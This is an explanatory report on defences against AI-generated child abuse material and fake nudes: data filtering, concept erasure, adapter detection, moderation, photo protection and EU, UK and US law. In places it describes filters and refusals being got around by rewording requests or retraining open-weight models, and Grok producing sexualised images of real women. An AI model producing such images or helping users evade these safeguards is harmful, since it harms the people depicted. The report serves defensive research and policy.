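When the researchers trained the filtered models further on some pictures of children, most of the remaining benefit disappeared, and people needed at most one more attempt than with an unfiltered model. The filter also made no significant difference to models personalised to depict a particular child.

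To test whether a perfect filter on the training data would do better, the researchers chose a Pokémon character too new for Stable Diffusion 1.4 to have seen in training. None of their prompts produced the character. After further training, 87 of 100 pictures showed the character wearing glasses.

Creţu and colleagues conclude that filtering images of children out of training data gives closed models limited protection and open-weight models none. Many people would never train an open-weight model themselves, but they can download an adapter that someone else has trained.

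Filtering also has side effects. With one of the two training sets, the filtered model became worse at drawing playgrounds, probably because most pictures of playgrounds had children in them. An earlier team removed every picture of a person, and its model then could not draw people, a limitation few customers would accept. Removing children from the data does not help adult victims. Removing nudity would help them, but only until someone trained the model on nude images again.

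### Erasing a concept from a finished model

Retraining a large model from scratch is expensive, so developers also try to change finished ones. Concept erasure, or unlearning, adjusts a model's parameters so that it behaves as if it had never been trained on a particular concept, such as nudity. *Evaluation without Generation* (Suriyakumar, Sekhari and colleagues, 2026) reports that Civitai uses a form of concept erasure to keep its online generator from producing CSAM. The method suits a hosted generator because visitors cannot retrain the model. It does not identify abusive models that users upload, so Civitai still depends on reports to find them.

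Kale and colleagues explain that current erasure methods are approximate. They make the model less likely to produce the unwanted concept, but some prompts can still bring it back. An exact method would leave the model as if it had never been trained on images of that concept, and the most reliable way to achieve that is to retrain it without them. The difference matters most for CSAM, because generating even one image is a crime. The owner of an ordinary photo editor who wants to discourage fake nudes could accept an occasional failure.

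Developers also have to decide which concepts to erase from a model. Erasing nudity affects illustrators who draw fictional adults as well as people who want fake nudes of a colleague. If developers instead erase one actress's likeness, they protect only her, and only partly, because an image-editing model can take her face from a photograph.

Qiwei and colleagues raise the more basic objection that erasure and built-in filters depend on whoever runs the model wanting them to work. The owner of a nudify site can undo the erasure with further training.

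### Making safeguards survive further training

Some researchers are trying to make models that resist harmful retraining. Kale and colleagues describe "self-destructing" models, which people can adapt for permitted tasks but which get worse if trained on a forbidden one. Henderson and colleagues proposed the idea in 2023 for software that classifies data, and others have since explored it for image generators.

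Creţu and colleagues offer a way to judge whether a safeguard is strong enough:

t₁ + t₂ × Q ≥ t_max

Here t₁ is the time needed to adapt the model, t₂ the time to make and check one picture, and Q the number of attempts needed for a likely success. The developer chooses t_max, the time the safeguard should hold, for example 20 years. Users of a closed model usually can't adapt it, so t₁ is zero and the developer has to make Q enormous. Adapting an open-weight model would have to take about as much effort as training a new one. In the researchers' tests, it took less than an hour.

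Kale and colleagues identify several gaps in this work. Most of it concerns retraining the whole model, whereas people who make CSAM often use LoRA adapters. A good safeguard would also let people train a model on images of children or on adult nudity but not on both, and researchers have hardly begun to study how. Developers often build these defences by practising on the harmful task, which they can't lawfully do with CSAM.

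Adult NCII is even harder to block because the forbidden task closely resembles a permitted one. A performer who trains a model on her own face uses the same kind of pictures and the same process as a stranger who trains one on her face. A tamper-resistant model might block all nudity, but it couldn't block only the nudity that the person depicted hadn't agreed to.

### Checking names and matching files at the repository

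Once a model is public, the next chance to stop abuse is when someone uploads an adapter to a repository. The repository can search the names, tags and descriptions that uploaders provide, which takes little effort. This would have caught the files with pornographic names that Transformer found on Hugging Face, but not the copies called "Test model".

Training records inside an adapter's file are a little more informative. Africa and colleagues, of the UK AI Security Institute, studied 13,224 adapters with detailed records and found that only 22 combined two training choices that can help conceal an adapter's subject. This kind of obvious concealment therefore seems rare, but most adapters on the site lacked detailed records.

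File matching can identify a banned file however the uploader names or describes it. Software calculates a hash, a short code derived from a file's contents, for each banned file and compares it with the hash of every new upload. If Civitai had shared the hashes of the models it deleted in May 2025, Hugging Face could have recognised any copies with unchanged contents.

Kale and colleagues report that some companies already block known CSAM models this way. The method misses a file with even a small change, and it can't recognise new models. Compiling a list of known models can also mean searching dark web forums devoted to child abuse, which is distressing and legally risky. A list of celebrity adapters would be much easier to compile, because Civitai had the files on its own servers.

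### Detecting what an adapter has learned

Researchers have recently found ways to estimate what an adapter depicts without trusting its description or making a picture. Africa and colleagues work directly from the numbers in the file. An adapter changes one of the base model's matrices by adding BA. In the simplest case, where the adapter has learned a single thing, that change has the form

BA = γwaᵀ

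The list of numbers a represents the cue that activates the adapter, such as a trigger word, w represents what the adapter then adds to the picture, and γ is the strength of the effect. For an input x, the adapter adds

BAx = γ(aᵀx)w

The bracketed part is a single number that measures how well the input matches the cue. Changing the cue or the strength changes the size of the addition, but the addition is still a multiple of w. Real adapters contain several such patterns in many matrices, so the researchers extracted the strongest pattern from each matrix and trained simple software to recognise the subject from these patterns.

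Researchers tested the method on 957 adapters of harmless subjects, including birds, textures and 300 sets of faces grouped by apparent age. Its score was how often it ranked an adapter of the right type above one of another type, so guessing would score 0.5 and a perfect method 1. It scored 0.993 at telling children, young people and adults apart. When the researchers hid the age of the people an adapter depicted, the overall score fell to 0.83, though it was still 0.96 for children. The method made no confident mistakes on 627 adapters that had nothing to do with age.

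These results are good, but they only show how well the method detects age, which isn't enough to identify abuse. A grandfather may train an adapter on photos of his grandchildren to make birthday cards, and this method would flag it as depicting children. The researchers never tested it on an adapter that combined children with sexual content. They also had to train a separate detector for each base model.

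Suriyakumar and colleagues did test adapters made for CSAM, which they accessed through authorised organisations without handling any abuse images. Their method loads the adapter into its base model, starts from random noise and records the activity inside the network as it works, but never turns the result into a picture. They repeat this with m different samples of noise and average the results:

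Φ = (1/m) Σⱼ H(νⱼ)

Here νⱼ is one noise sample and H(νⱼ) is the activity it produces. The average, Φ, is a profile of the adapter. Software can compare this profile with those of known SFW, NSFW and CSAM adapters.

The method identified all 126 CSAM adapters in the test, but the samples were small and each base model needed its own detector. If a detector misses a share q of CSAM adapters, its chance of catching all n in a sample is (1 − q)ⁿ. The last column below gives the value of q at which that chance falls to 5%.

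| Base model | CSAM adapters tested | Missed | Miss rate that the test cannot rule out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | 18 | 0 | Up to 15% |
| SDXL, a larger version of Stable Diffusion | 34 | 0 | Up to 8% |
| Flux | 74 | 0 | Up to 4% |

Even these limits assume that the adapters were typical of those in circulation, which is hard to establish.

False alarms would create more work for moderators. The software flagged up to about 4% of the other adapters, depending on the base model and the type of adapter, although some of the NSFW ones may really have been trained on CSAM. Civitai held 221,304 adapters in January 2025, so a false-alarm rate of 4% would mean almost 9,000 wrong flags, and even 1% would mean more than 2,000. Moderators couldn't check a flagged adapter by generating an image with it, because that could be a crime in the United States.

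The researchers also compared their method with a simpler one that had relied partly on a difference between SFW and NSFW files unrelated to the files' subjects. When the researchers removed that difference, the simpler method's score fell from 0.920 to 0.832, while their own method's rose slightly, from 0.924 to 0.943.

Both teams examined one adapter at a time, so neither method would catch a tame likeness adapter that users combine with an NSFW model.

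### Asking for proof of consent

Inspecting a file cannot establish whether the person it depicts agreed to it. A repository could ask the uploader for evidence of consent. For example, it might check an identity document, take a live photograph and compare the photograph with pictures that the adapter produces. A performer could then publish an adapter of herself, and a man who justified a bounty by saying it depicted his wife would have to involve her.

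This check would work only if the site knew that an adapter depicted a real person. An uploader could avoid it by describing the subject as fictional, unless moderators recognised her. The site would store identity documents and face scans of people who make adult content, and a leak could expose them to the kind of harassment the check was meant to prevent. Agreeing to publish an adapter also does not mean agreeing to everything that strangers make with it.

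### Moderating requests and results

Operators of hosted tools can check the prompt and any uploaded photograph before the model runs (input moderation), and check the generated picture before the user sees it (output moderation). Checking the prompt first avoids generating pictures that the user will never receive. Output moderation can catch a nude that resulted from an innocent-sounding request.

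For adult nudity, the main problem is that operators don't use existing filters. Daffalla and colleagues found in tests that face-swap apps can block nude swaps, but only 3% of the popular Hugging Face Spaces that AI Forensics examined had code for output moderation.

Filters are less dependable when a request is ambiguous. A filter that detects nudity may allow a picture of a clothed woman in a degrading pose, and a stricter one may block a family's beach photographs. Users also reword their requests to get past filters, as people did after xAI restricted Grok.

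CSAM filters are also hard to test, because most companies have no lawful access to the material. According to Kale and colleagues, the prompts that testers invent may not resemble what offenders write, and organisations with access have no public benchmark for comparing their filters. They recommend that companies share the abusive requests they receive with one another, which would let a small firm learn from attempts on a large one.

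### AI Forensics' prototype

Repositories could also test the hosted tools their users publish. In August 2026, Bouchaud and Faddoul of AI Forensics built a system that finds Hugging Face Spaces that can undress people in photographs. It sends a test photograph to a Space and examines the image it returns.

A sexual result alone isn't enough for a flag, because a tool may have replaced the person with an invented adult. The system therefore also uses face-recognition software to compare the two pictures. If x is the test photograph and y is the result, it flags the tool when

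S(y) ≥ s and F(x, y) ≥ f

S(y) measures how sexual the result is, F(x, y) measures how similar the two faces are, and s and f are the thresholds the scores must reach.

Someone has to choose those thresholds, and Bouchaud and Faddoul acknowledge that the one for faces is arbitrary. If it is too high, the system will miss tools that slightly distort a woman's face but leave her recognisable to her friends. If it is too low, the system will flag tools that substitute a lookalike.

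The sexual-content score has a similar weakness. Some visitors to AI Forensics' decoy Spaces asked for sexualised poses in which the woman stayed dressed, and software that looks for naked body parts would not count the results as sexual.

The system also needs a photograph to compare with the result, so it can't assess a tool that draws a celebrity from her name alone. Bouchaud and Faddoul suggest adding software that recognises famous faces. The limitation matters little for image editors, because few of the NCII requests their decoys received concerned public figures, but it would matter more for likeness adapters, many of which depict celebrities.

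After AI Forensics published its July study, some critics argued that Hugging Face could not moderate Spaces because each one runs whatever code its author wrote. Bouchaud and Faddoul replied that about 46 of the 55 image-editing Spaces then trending (83%) used Gradio, a common toolkit that generally lets other programs send requests to a Space. An automatic test could therefore reach most of the popular image-editing Spaces. Their own system found several Spaces that could undress people, so the approach is feasible. They have not published how many such Spaces it missed or how many harmless ones it flagged.

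### Why a scan still needs human reviewers

To see why those two error rates matter, suppose a platform scans 10,000 tools, 200 of which can produce NCII. The scanner detects 90% of those 200 and wrongly flags 2% of the rest.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can produce NCII | 180 | 20 | 200 |
| Cannot produce NCII | 196 | 9,604 | 9,800 |
| All tools | 376 | 9,624 | 10,000 |

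More than half of the scanner's flags are wrong, even though its error rate is low for both harmless and dangerous tools. Harmless tools outnumber dangerous ones by 49 to 1, so the 2% of harmless tools it wrongly flags outnumber the 90% of dangerous tools it correctly flags. If the platform removed every flagged tool, 196 developers would lose a harmless one.

The scan is still useful because reviewers would have to check 376 tools instead of 10,000. At five minutes each, that would take about 31 hours instead of more than 800.

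The results also depend on which tools the platform scans. Most of the leading image editors that AI Forensics tested could undress a woman in an image. If 70 of 100 image editors could do this, the same scanner would correctly flag 63 of them and probably wrongly flag at most one of the other 30. A platform with few moderators should therefore start with popular image editors.

A marketplace also has to decide whether a flagged tool stays available while it awaits review. Qiwei and colleagues argue that temporarily restricting consensual content by mistake is often reversible, whereas failing to stop sexual abuse is not. That supports suspending a flagged tool immediately if someone reviews it quickly. If the review took a month, the developer of a photo restoration tool would reasonably object to the suspension.

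### Protecting a photograph in advance

The measures so far depend on a developer or platform choosing to act. Photo protection is something people can do for themselves. Software adds a faint pattern to a picture before its owner posts it:

x′ = x + δ, where no value in δ exceeds ε

Some tools try to protect a photograph by adding a pattern too faint for people to notice. PhotoGuard, from 2023, adds a pattern that disrupts image-editing models, so that an edited version of the photograph looks wrong. Anti-DreamBooth, from the same year, targets personalisation. A model trained on the protected photographs should learn a poor likeness of the person.

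Kale and colleagues cite 2025 research in which protections of this type failed after simple image processing. These protections may also stop working when developers release a new model, and a photograph that someone saved years ago keeps its old protection. Qiwei and colleagues mention newer work that aims to make the patterns harder to remove and much cheaper to produce.

One argument for imperfect protection is that a teenager or former partner who wants a fake nude may give up if the first attempt fails, even though an experienced user would not. This is plausible, but it rests on how people are likely to behave rather than on a measured result.

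Critics say these tools give victims false hope. A woman who protects every picture she posts still has no control over her school's yearbook, a friend's holiday album or photographs she posted before the software existed, and an abuser needs only one unprotected picture. The tools also leave the work to the person at risk, though a social network could do some of it by automatically protecting every uploaded photograph.

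Researchers have trouble measuring how well the protection works in the cases that matter most, because testing whether it prevents someone from digitally undressing a child in a photograph would require them to attempt it themselves.

### Matching abusive images after they spread

Once an abusive picture exists, platforms can use hashes to find copies of it. Unlike the hashes used for model files, those used for pictures are similar when the pictures are similar, so software can often recognise a resized copy. StopNCII, a free service for adults, creates the hash on the victim's own device, and participating platforms receive only the hash.

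Child protection groups keep similar lists of known CSAM. The Internet Watch Foundation (IWF) offers small businesses a matching tool, described in its *Image Intercept*. The British regulator Ofcom is extending its hash-matching rules to more sites, including pornography services, according to the IWF's *Ofcom tightens rules on child sexual abuse imagery*.

Hash matching helps someone whose former partner keeps uploading the same fake nude, because she doesn't have to report each copy. But it finds only pictures that somebody has already identified, so a newly generated one will not match. A victim also needs a copy of the picture to create the hash, so StopNCII can't help her with images she has heard about but never seen. Sites that don't take part can ignore the list of hashes.

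### Why watermarks don't prevent abuse

A watermark is a hidden signal in a picture that software can detect. Google's SynthID adds one when Google's models generate a picture. Another approach attaches a signed record of how a file was made and edited. Both can help a newspaper avoid publishing a fake photograph of a politician.

Neither measure stops anyone from making a fake nude, and a label does little to help the woman depicted. Qiwei and colleagues reviewed 39 widely cited papers on defences against deepfakes and found that 34 never mentioned non-consensual intimate imagery (NCII). The other five mentioned it only in passing, and none designed a defence against it.

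Qiwei and colleagues also describe ways authenticity tools could make things worse. If a platform mainly requires users to label synthetic images, an abuser might label a fake nude and leave it online. A victim whose real photograph was leaked may be able to protect herself by saying it could be fake, until a detector publicly confirms that it is real. They therefore recommend that platforms use detection privately, to decide which images to hide or review, rather than publicly label suspected NCII.

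Watermarks may be more useful to investigators. Kale and colleagues suggest that they could show which models produce abusive pictures, so that developers can fix them, and could help police work out whether a child in a picture needs rescuing. Both uses depend on the watermark remaining in the picture. The Internet Watch Foundation reports that metadata in adapters and pictures can often be removed entirely, and nobody can make the owner of an open-weight model keep its watermark on.

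### The legal obstacle to testing for CSAM

Developers usually find weaknesses in a safeguard by trying to get past it. AI Forensics could test image editors on adults because it used a picture of a woman who did not exist. With CSAM, US law prohibits even a developer from deliberately generating the material to see whether a safeguard works. Kale and colleagues set out who can do what, mainly under US law:

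| | See CSAM | Use hashes of known CSAM | Train a model on CSAM | Generate CSAM for a test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General public | No | No | No | No |
| AI companies | Only in limited cases | Yes | Only in limited cases | No |
| Reporting hotlines | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Law enforcement | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Only law enforcement can directly test whether a model produces CSAM, and the researchers note that agencies may lack the money or technical expertise to do so. Developers either test with harmless substitutes, such as the glasses in Creţu and colleagues' study, or don't test at all. Substitutes can show that models combine separate concepts, but not how often a particular model would produce CSAM.

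In the United States, the legal scholar Riana Pfefferkorn argues that testers work "with one hand tied behind their backs" while offenders face no such limits. She wants Congress to pass a narrow safe harbour that would let companies test their models without fear of prosecution, according to Tech Policy Press' *How Congress Could Stifle the Onslaught of AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Material*. Arkansas has an exception for such testing, but it does not protect testers from federal law. OpenAI's *Child Protection Blueprint* asks states for a safe harbour covering good-faith work to prevent CSAM, but that would not give protection from federal law either unless Congress also acted.

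Britain went further in November 2025, when the government proposed letting "authorised testers", including technology firms and child safety charities, check models before release, as the BBC's *UK seeking to curb AI child sex abuse imagery with tougher testing* reported. *Letter from Lord Hanson to Lord Davies detailing government amendments* (2025) explains that the proposal covered NCII and extreme pornography as well as CSAM. Ministers would make regulations giving authorised people a defence to the relevant offences, according to an explanatory document from the UK Parliament. The government attached the proposal to a bill that became law on 29 April 2026, but only some of the bill's provisions took effect on 29 June, according to DWF's *Crime and Policing Act 2026* (2026).

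There are good reasons to keep such permission narrow. Each successful test creates a new abuse image that someone has to see and then either store securely or destroy, and a broad exception could give offenders an excuse. Kale and colleagues want access limited to vetted institutions working in secure conditions. The Internet Watch Foundation, which can already lawfully view and keep CSAM, has offered to act as an independent tester.

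Authorised testing would suit a company about to release a major model better than a repository that receives thousands of adapters. A few testers could examine the company's model thoroughly and repeat the tests after each update, but they could not do the same for every adapter uploaded to a repository. Repositories would still need screening methods that don't generate images, and could send the testers only the adapters those methods flag.

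## What does the law demand of those who make, host and sell the tools?

Most laws on fake nudes used to cover only the people who shared them. Since 2 December 2026, the European Union has also banned AI systems that make them. US federal law requires platforms to remove a reported image within 48 hours but mostly leaves regulation of the tools to the states. In England and Wales, it is a crime to make such an image of an adult, even if nobody else sees it.

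| Act | European Union | United States | England and Wales |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sharing an image | Directive 2024/1385, which countries must put into national law by June 2027 | Take It Down Act | A crime since January 2024 |
| Making an image | Mostly national law | Federal crime if it shows a real child; state laws vary for adults | A crime since February 2026 |
| Supplying the tool | AI Act ban since December 2026 | Some state laws | Offence planned under the Crime and Policing Act 2026 |
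| Hosting or advertising the tool | Digital Services Act | Some state laws, limited by platform immunity | Online Safety Act |

### Sharing an image

The Take It Down Act, which became US law in May 2025, makes it a federal crime to knowingly publish an intimate image of someone without consent. The maximum sentence is two years in prison if the image shows an adult and three if it shows a child. The Act covers AI-generated images, which it calls "digital forgeries". For a forgery of an adult, prosecutors must also prove that the publisher meant to cause harm or did cause it, and that the image is not a matter of public concern.

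The Act covers a forgery only if a reasonable person could not tell it from an authentic picture. This test fits a fake nude passed around a school as real, but it is harder to apply to Grok's pictures on X, where anyone reading the thread could see that a chatbot had just made them. Many of those pictures also showed women in bikinis, so they fall outside the Act's definition of an intimate image.

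Since 19 May 2026, US law has required sites and apps built around users' content to remove an intimate image within 48 hours of a valid request, and to make reasonable efforts to remove identical copies. The person in the picture, or someone acting for her, must sign the request, identify the image, give contact details and state in good faith that she did not consent. The Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency, can seek penalties from platforms that don't comply.

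Civil liberties groups such as the Electronic Frontier Foundation object mainly to this removal duty. A platform that wrongly keeps an image up risks a penalty, while the Take It Down Act protects one that removes a lawful image in good faith, so it is safer for platforms to delete whatever anyone reports. US copyright law lets an uploader contest a removal and penalises people who knowingly make false claims, but the Act does neither. A performer whose rival falsely reports her work, or a newspaper that publishes a newsworthy picture, therefore depends on the platform to investigate within two days. Critics also fear selective enforcement, and Donald Trump added to that fear in March 2025 when he told Congress he would use the law for himself.

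Supporters reply that a fake can spread through a school in an afternoon, so waiting to hear both sides would take too long. That is a strong reason to remove images quickly, but it doesn't explain why uploaders can't appeal afterwards. Congress could have kept the 48-hour limit and still let them ask for an image to be restored.

EU law sets no fixed removal deadline, whereas the United States and, more recently, the United Kingdom have 48-hour rules, as Shultz, Heumann and colleagues (2026) note in *Targeted and Ignored*. They searched 200 websites for the names of all 720 members of the European Parliament and linked 50 of them to deepfake pornography, including about one in six of the female members. But they found manipulated images still online for only eight of the 50. Another 22 appeared on gateway pages, which link to a nudify app and may contain no fake image to remove.

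Directive 2024/1385, on violence against women, requires EU countries to punish people who make non-consensual intimate images available to the public, or threaten to, when this is likely to cause serious harm. Its clause on altered images covers images that make someone appear to take part in sexually explicit activities. A fake image of a woman standing naked may therefore fall outside that clause, although national law can go further.

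England and Wales have a broader offence. Prosecutors do not have to prove that the person who shared an image meant to cause distress, and the offence can cover a picture of someone wearing only underwear.

### Making an image

Since 6 February 2026, it has been an offence in England and Wales to intentionally create a fake intimate image of an adult without their consent, or to ask someone else to. Under the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, a request is an offence even if nobody carries it out, so posting a bounty for a fake nude of a non-consenting colleague is enough. The law also covers creating an image and keeping it private, although whether that wrongs anyone is a harder question.

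The US Take It Down Act does not punish someone who makes a fake nude of an adult without sharing it. In January 2026, after the Grok episode, the Senate passed the DEFIANCE Act, a bill that would let victims sue anyone who shares such images or makes them with intent to share them.

The new EU ban covers the "use" of a banned system, but probably not by everyone. It applies to "deployers", and the AI Act's definition of a deployer excludes people using a system for a personal, non-professional activity. Stanciuc (2026), in *EU ban on AI nudification apps takes effect*, is therefore probably too broad in writing that the ban covers anyone who uses an app for nudification. A studio that sells fake nudes is a deployer, but a boy who makes a fake nude of a classmate at home probably isn't, and his case depends on national criminal law. It is less clear whether the ban applies if he posts the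 image or charges a friend for it.

### What the EU ban covers

The European Parliament's lead negotiators left the ban on nudification apps out of their first draft, according to Digital Watch's *EU split widens over ban on AI nudification apps*, but the outcry over Grok strengthened the case for naming these tools in the AI Act. Parliament approved the change in June by 423 votes to 57.

The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) adds two points to the list of prohibited practices in Article 5 of the AI Act. Point (ba) covers AI systems that generate or alter realistic images, video or audio of an identifiable person's intimate parts, or of that person in sexually explicit activities, without consent. Point (bb) covers systems that generate child sexual abuse material, regardless of consent.

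Under the article and its recitals (the explanatory notes at the start of an EU law), a picture can be realistic even if the body doesn't match the person's real one, so the operator of a nudify app can't use the fact that the model invented the body as a defence. But neither the article nor the recitals define "identifiable" or specify who must be able to recognise the person. A stranger might not recognise a schoolgirl in a blurred fake, while everyone in her class would. If only famous or named people counted as identifiable, the ban would not protect most of the people whose photographs reached AI Forensics' decoy tools.

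Consent must be "freely-given, specific, informed, unambiguous and explicit", and it must cover the particular generation or alteration. A woman who posted a beach photograph has not consented to a nude version of it, and a performer who sells real nude pictures of herself has not consented to generated ones.

The ban also has some deliberate gaps:

- It leaves out cartoons, pictures of invented adults, and partly nude pictures that show neither intimate parts nor sexual activity. Many of Grok's bikini pictures would therefore have been outside a ban that Grok helped to bring about.
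- It permits edits to an existing nude that do not expose more of the body or change the sexual activity shown. The recitals give changing the background as an example, yet someone could use that to place a leaked nude in the woman's own office.
- It allows medical uses, including some in which a patient can't consent.
- For CSAM, it allows testing of a system's safeguards where national law recognises a defence for people with a legitimate reason. Companies in countries without such a defence still face the obstacle that prevents American developers from testing directly.

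The AI Act's exemption for open-source systems does not extend to prohibited practices, so distributing a tool for free does not excuse a provider from those prohibitions. Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a marked-up copy of the amended law, shows that the Act also applies to providers in other countries that supply the EU.

### A dedicated nudify app

A provider breaks the ban by supplying a system whose intended purpose is to make the prohibited material. The simplest case is an app advertised as a way to undress women in photographs. It would still break the ban if it had a filter that blocked a few celebrities.

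Its operator might argue that the app is only for people who consent. The recitals allow for such a business if it can reliably collect and demonstrate the consent of the person depicted. Most of the nudify sites that Gibson and colleagues examined fell far short of this, at best asking the customer to confirm that the person had agreed.

The developers of the apps that *WIRED* found disguised as pet-portrait makers and language tutors could deny that nudity was the apps' purpose. They would still have difficulty with the second part of the test, which covers what a system does as well as what its maker intended.

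### A general image editor with weak filters

If a system has another purpose, a regulator must establish that the prohibited images are a "reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome" that takes no significant technical modification to achieve, and that the system lacks reasonable and adequate safeguards. A photo editor that undresses people when asked in plain words could meet both conditions, even if most customers use it for ordinary edits.

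AI Forensics' test of prominent editing models is good evidence that the outcome was foreseeable, but weaker evidence that it was reproducible, because the researchers tried each model only once. An investigator would also have to show that the editor handles photographs of real people the same way it handled the AI-generated picture in the test.

The recitals list measures that a provider could take, including cleaning training data, training the model to refuse, filtering results and detecting abusive users. A provider must also correct misuse that it observes or others report. Köver (2026) notes in *Wie die EU sexualisierte Deepfakes eindämmen will* that OpenAI and Google already block requests for nudes of real people, though users can get around the blocks. A company would not necessarily be in breach because a user got around a block once, but it might be if it ignored reports that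 this had happened.

Article 5 requires safeguards to "reliably prevent" the images. The recitals are more lenient, allowing state-of-the-art measures that "sufficiently reduce" the likelihood of such images, and neither sets a numerical threshold. The difference between preventing and reducing matters at scale, because a filter that stopped 99% of a million attempts would still let 10,000 through.

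Open-weight models raise a further difficulty because their users can remove a filter or load an adapter made by someone else. Retraining a model for weeks is clearly a significant modification, but the law doesn't settle whether loading a ready-made adapter, which takes a few clicks, also counts as one. If it does, a developer could release a model that easily makes nudes with a common adapter and leave the responsibility to others. Otherwise, almost any capable open-weight model might be at legal risk, since its developer can't control what people add to it.

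Campaigners disagree about where responsibility should lie. In *Addition to the AI Act*, Podgoršek and Vieth-Ditlmann (2026) support the ban but want its wording to protect legitimate uses. According to Köver, their organisation, AlgorithmWatch, warned that making open-source developers liable for every misuse would hold back research and leave the market to a few large companies. Shultz and colleagues want the rules to cover the misuse of open-weight models.

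According to Köver, someone who removes the safeguards from an open model becomes responsible for the altered version as if it were a new system. This division of responsibility is sensible when the person is known, but it achieves little when someone uploads the altered model anonymously and disappears.

### A repository hosting someone else's adapter

If a user uploads an adapter of an actress to a repository, with tame sample pictures, the ban may not apply to the repository. Article 5 covers AI systems, and the AI Act's original recitals treat a model as a component that becomes a system only when someone adds other parts, such as a user interface. An adapter is less than a whole model, so a site that only stores one probably isn't supplying a banned system.

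However, a repository that loads the adapter into its own image generator and lets visitors type requests is supplying a working system under its own name and needs adequate safeguards. Hugging Face's Spaces fall in between, because a user writes the tool and Hugging Face runs it. The law defines the provider as whoever develops a system and supplies it under their own name or trademark, which suggests that the provider is the user. A regulator might argue that a tool running on Hugging Face's computers is partly Hugging Face's service.

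On 2 December, the European Commission published draft guidelines on the ban and invited comments until 8 January 2027, according to its *EU ban on AI 'nudification' apps starts to apply*. The final version won't settle how to interpret the ban. The Commission describes its 2025 guidelines on the older prohibitions as non-binding and leaves authoritative interpretation to the EU's Court of Justice.

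A repository that the AI Act doesn't cover still has duties under the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms. A host is generally not liable for illegal material it doesn't know about, but once it knows, it must act quickly to keep that protection. A report counts as knowledge if a careful host could recognise the illegality without a detailed legal examination. A host could easily do so for a file with an actress's name and a pornographic description, like those *Transformer* reported to Hugging Face, if the relevant country's law forbids it. A file called "Test model" would be much harder to judge. EU law also prevents governments from requiring hosts to monitor everything they store.

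It is still unclear what makes the adapter illegal. If it isn't a banned AI system, the actress may have to rely on national rights over her image or on data protection law, both of which the AI Act ban leaves intact. But these vary or require more legal analysis than a host can be expected to do. If the guidelines clearly stated when an adapter counts as part of a banned system, that would therefore help victims more than another general duty to respond to reports.

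The Digital Services Act's strongest duties, to assess and reduce risks across a whole service, apply only to platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. Shultz and colleagues argue that most of the harm occurs on small, often offshore sites that these duties don't cover. They would require payment firms, hosts, domain registrars and app stores to check their customers, and would extend the nudify ban to gateway pages, which advertise a tool without running one.

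On the day the ban took effect, the European Commission asked Google Play, Apple's App Store, Google Search and Meta how they were stopping nudify apps from spreading through their services and keeping minors from downloading them. These are requests for information, not findings that any of the four broke the law.

### Fines and enforcement in Europe

The maximum fine is €35 million or 7% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For small and medium-sized companies it is whichever is lower, as Jarovsky (2026), in *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today*, explains. The exception makes a large difference to nudify sites:

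| Example | Annual turnover | 7% of turnover | Maximum fine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small nudify operator | €2 million | €140,000 | €140,000 |
| Photo-app company just too large for the small-company rule | €100 million | €7 million | €35 million |
| Large technology company | €10 billion | €700 million | €700 million |

Even if one small company earned all of the $36 million a year that Indicator estimated nudify sites make, its maximum fine would be about $2.5 million. For a site like that, an order to stop matters more than the fine. The headline maximum mainly threatens established companies whose general tools have poor safeguards.

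National market surveillance authorities are the main enforcers, according to *EU ban on AI nudification apps takes effect* (Kitson, 2026). Germany has given the job to its network regulator, which received more than 40 new posts for its AI work. The Commission's AI Office supervises systems built into the largest platforms and search engines, and systems whose makers also developed the underlying general-purpose model. The AI Office would therefore supervise Grok on X, while a national authority would supervise a small nudify site.

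Some of those authorities did not yet exist. A week before the ban, 81 members of the European Parliament from green, left, liberal and social democratic groups asked the Commission in a letter for active enforcement from the first day, without waiting for complaints, according to a press release by the Austrian Greens (Grüne, 2026), one of whose members helped start the letter. Three countries still lacked a basis for enforcement. Austria had not named an authority, though the deadline was 2 August 2025.

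The other two were Belgium and Croatia, according to The Brussels Times' *EU ban on AI nudification tools takes effect* (2026). Belgium expected its telecoms regulator to take the main role and had set money aside, but its parliament had not scheduled a vote on the necessary law. The ban still applies in all three countries, and the European Commission says people can go directly to court. Going to court is a poor substitute for a regulator when a website is anonymous, because the victim would have to find out who runs it.

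### British and American laws on tools

The British government announced in December 2025 that it would make creating or supplying nudification tools an offence, and chose to do so through the Crime and Policing Bill. The bill also contained an offence, punishable by up to five years in prison, covering image generators designed to make CSAM. The bill is now law, but prosecutors can use each offence only once ministers have brought it into force.

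Existing British rules reach suppliers indirectly. In November 2025, Ofcom, which enforces the Online Safety Act, fined a nudify site's operator £50,000 for failing to use proper age checks to keep children from seeing pornography. The operator could have avoided the fine by using such checks, and the fine did nothing for the women in the pictures.

American states have gone further than Congress in targeting tools. California's AB 621, in force since January 2026, lets victims and public prosecutors sue people who knowingly facilitate, or recklessly help, the publication of deepfake pornography. It also covers businesses that supply nudify sites, such as hosting firms and payment processors. If a company receives evidence that it is supplying such a site and doesn't stop within 30 days, a court can presume that it is knowingly helping. This makes it harder for suppliers to defend themselves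 by saying they never asked what a customer sells.

Tennessee made it a crime in 2025 to possess or distribute software designed specifically to create AI-generated CSAM. A Minnesota bill from the same year proposed penalties of up to $500,000 each time a provider unlawfully gave someone in the state access to a nudify tool. The word "specifically" in laws like Tennessee's exempts general image models and the many ordinary apps that can be misused.

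Federal law limits what states can do to hosts. Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act of 1996 generally prevents courts from treating an online service as the publisher of information that someone else provided. A repository would argue that an adapter is information its user provided, so a state can't hold the repository liable for it. Section 230 doesn't limit federal criminal law, and US courts have denied its protection to services that materially contributed to what made the content unlawful.

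An image generator has a weaker claim to immunity. The user supplies a photograph and a sentence, but the company's model produces the nude, so the image is hard to describe as information provided entirely by someone else. On this reasoning, a site that only stores adapters has better protection than one that runs them, which is roughly the distinction the EU ban makes. The company that runs the generator can reply that its software only carried out the user's instruction.

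### Lawsuits and seizures

San Francisco's city attorney, David Chiu, brought the best-known case against nudify sites in August 2024. He sued the operators of 16 popular sites under California's unfair competition law, alleging they had broken state and federal laws on deepfake pornography and CSAM. By June 2025, ten of the sites had gone offline or become unavailable in California, and one company had agreed to pay $100,000 and stay out of the business.

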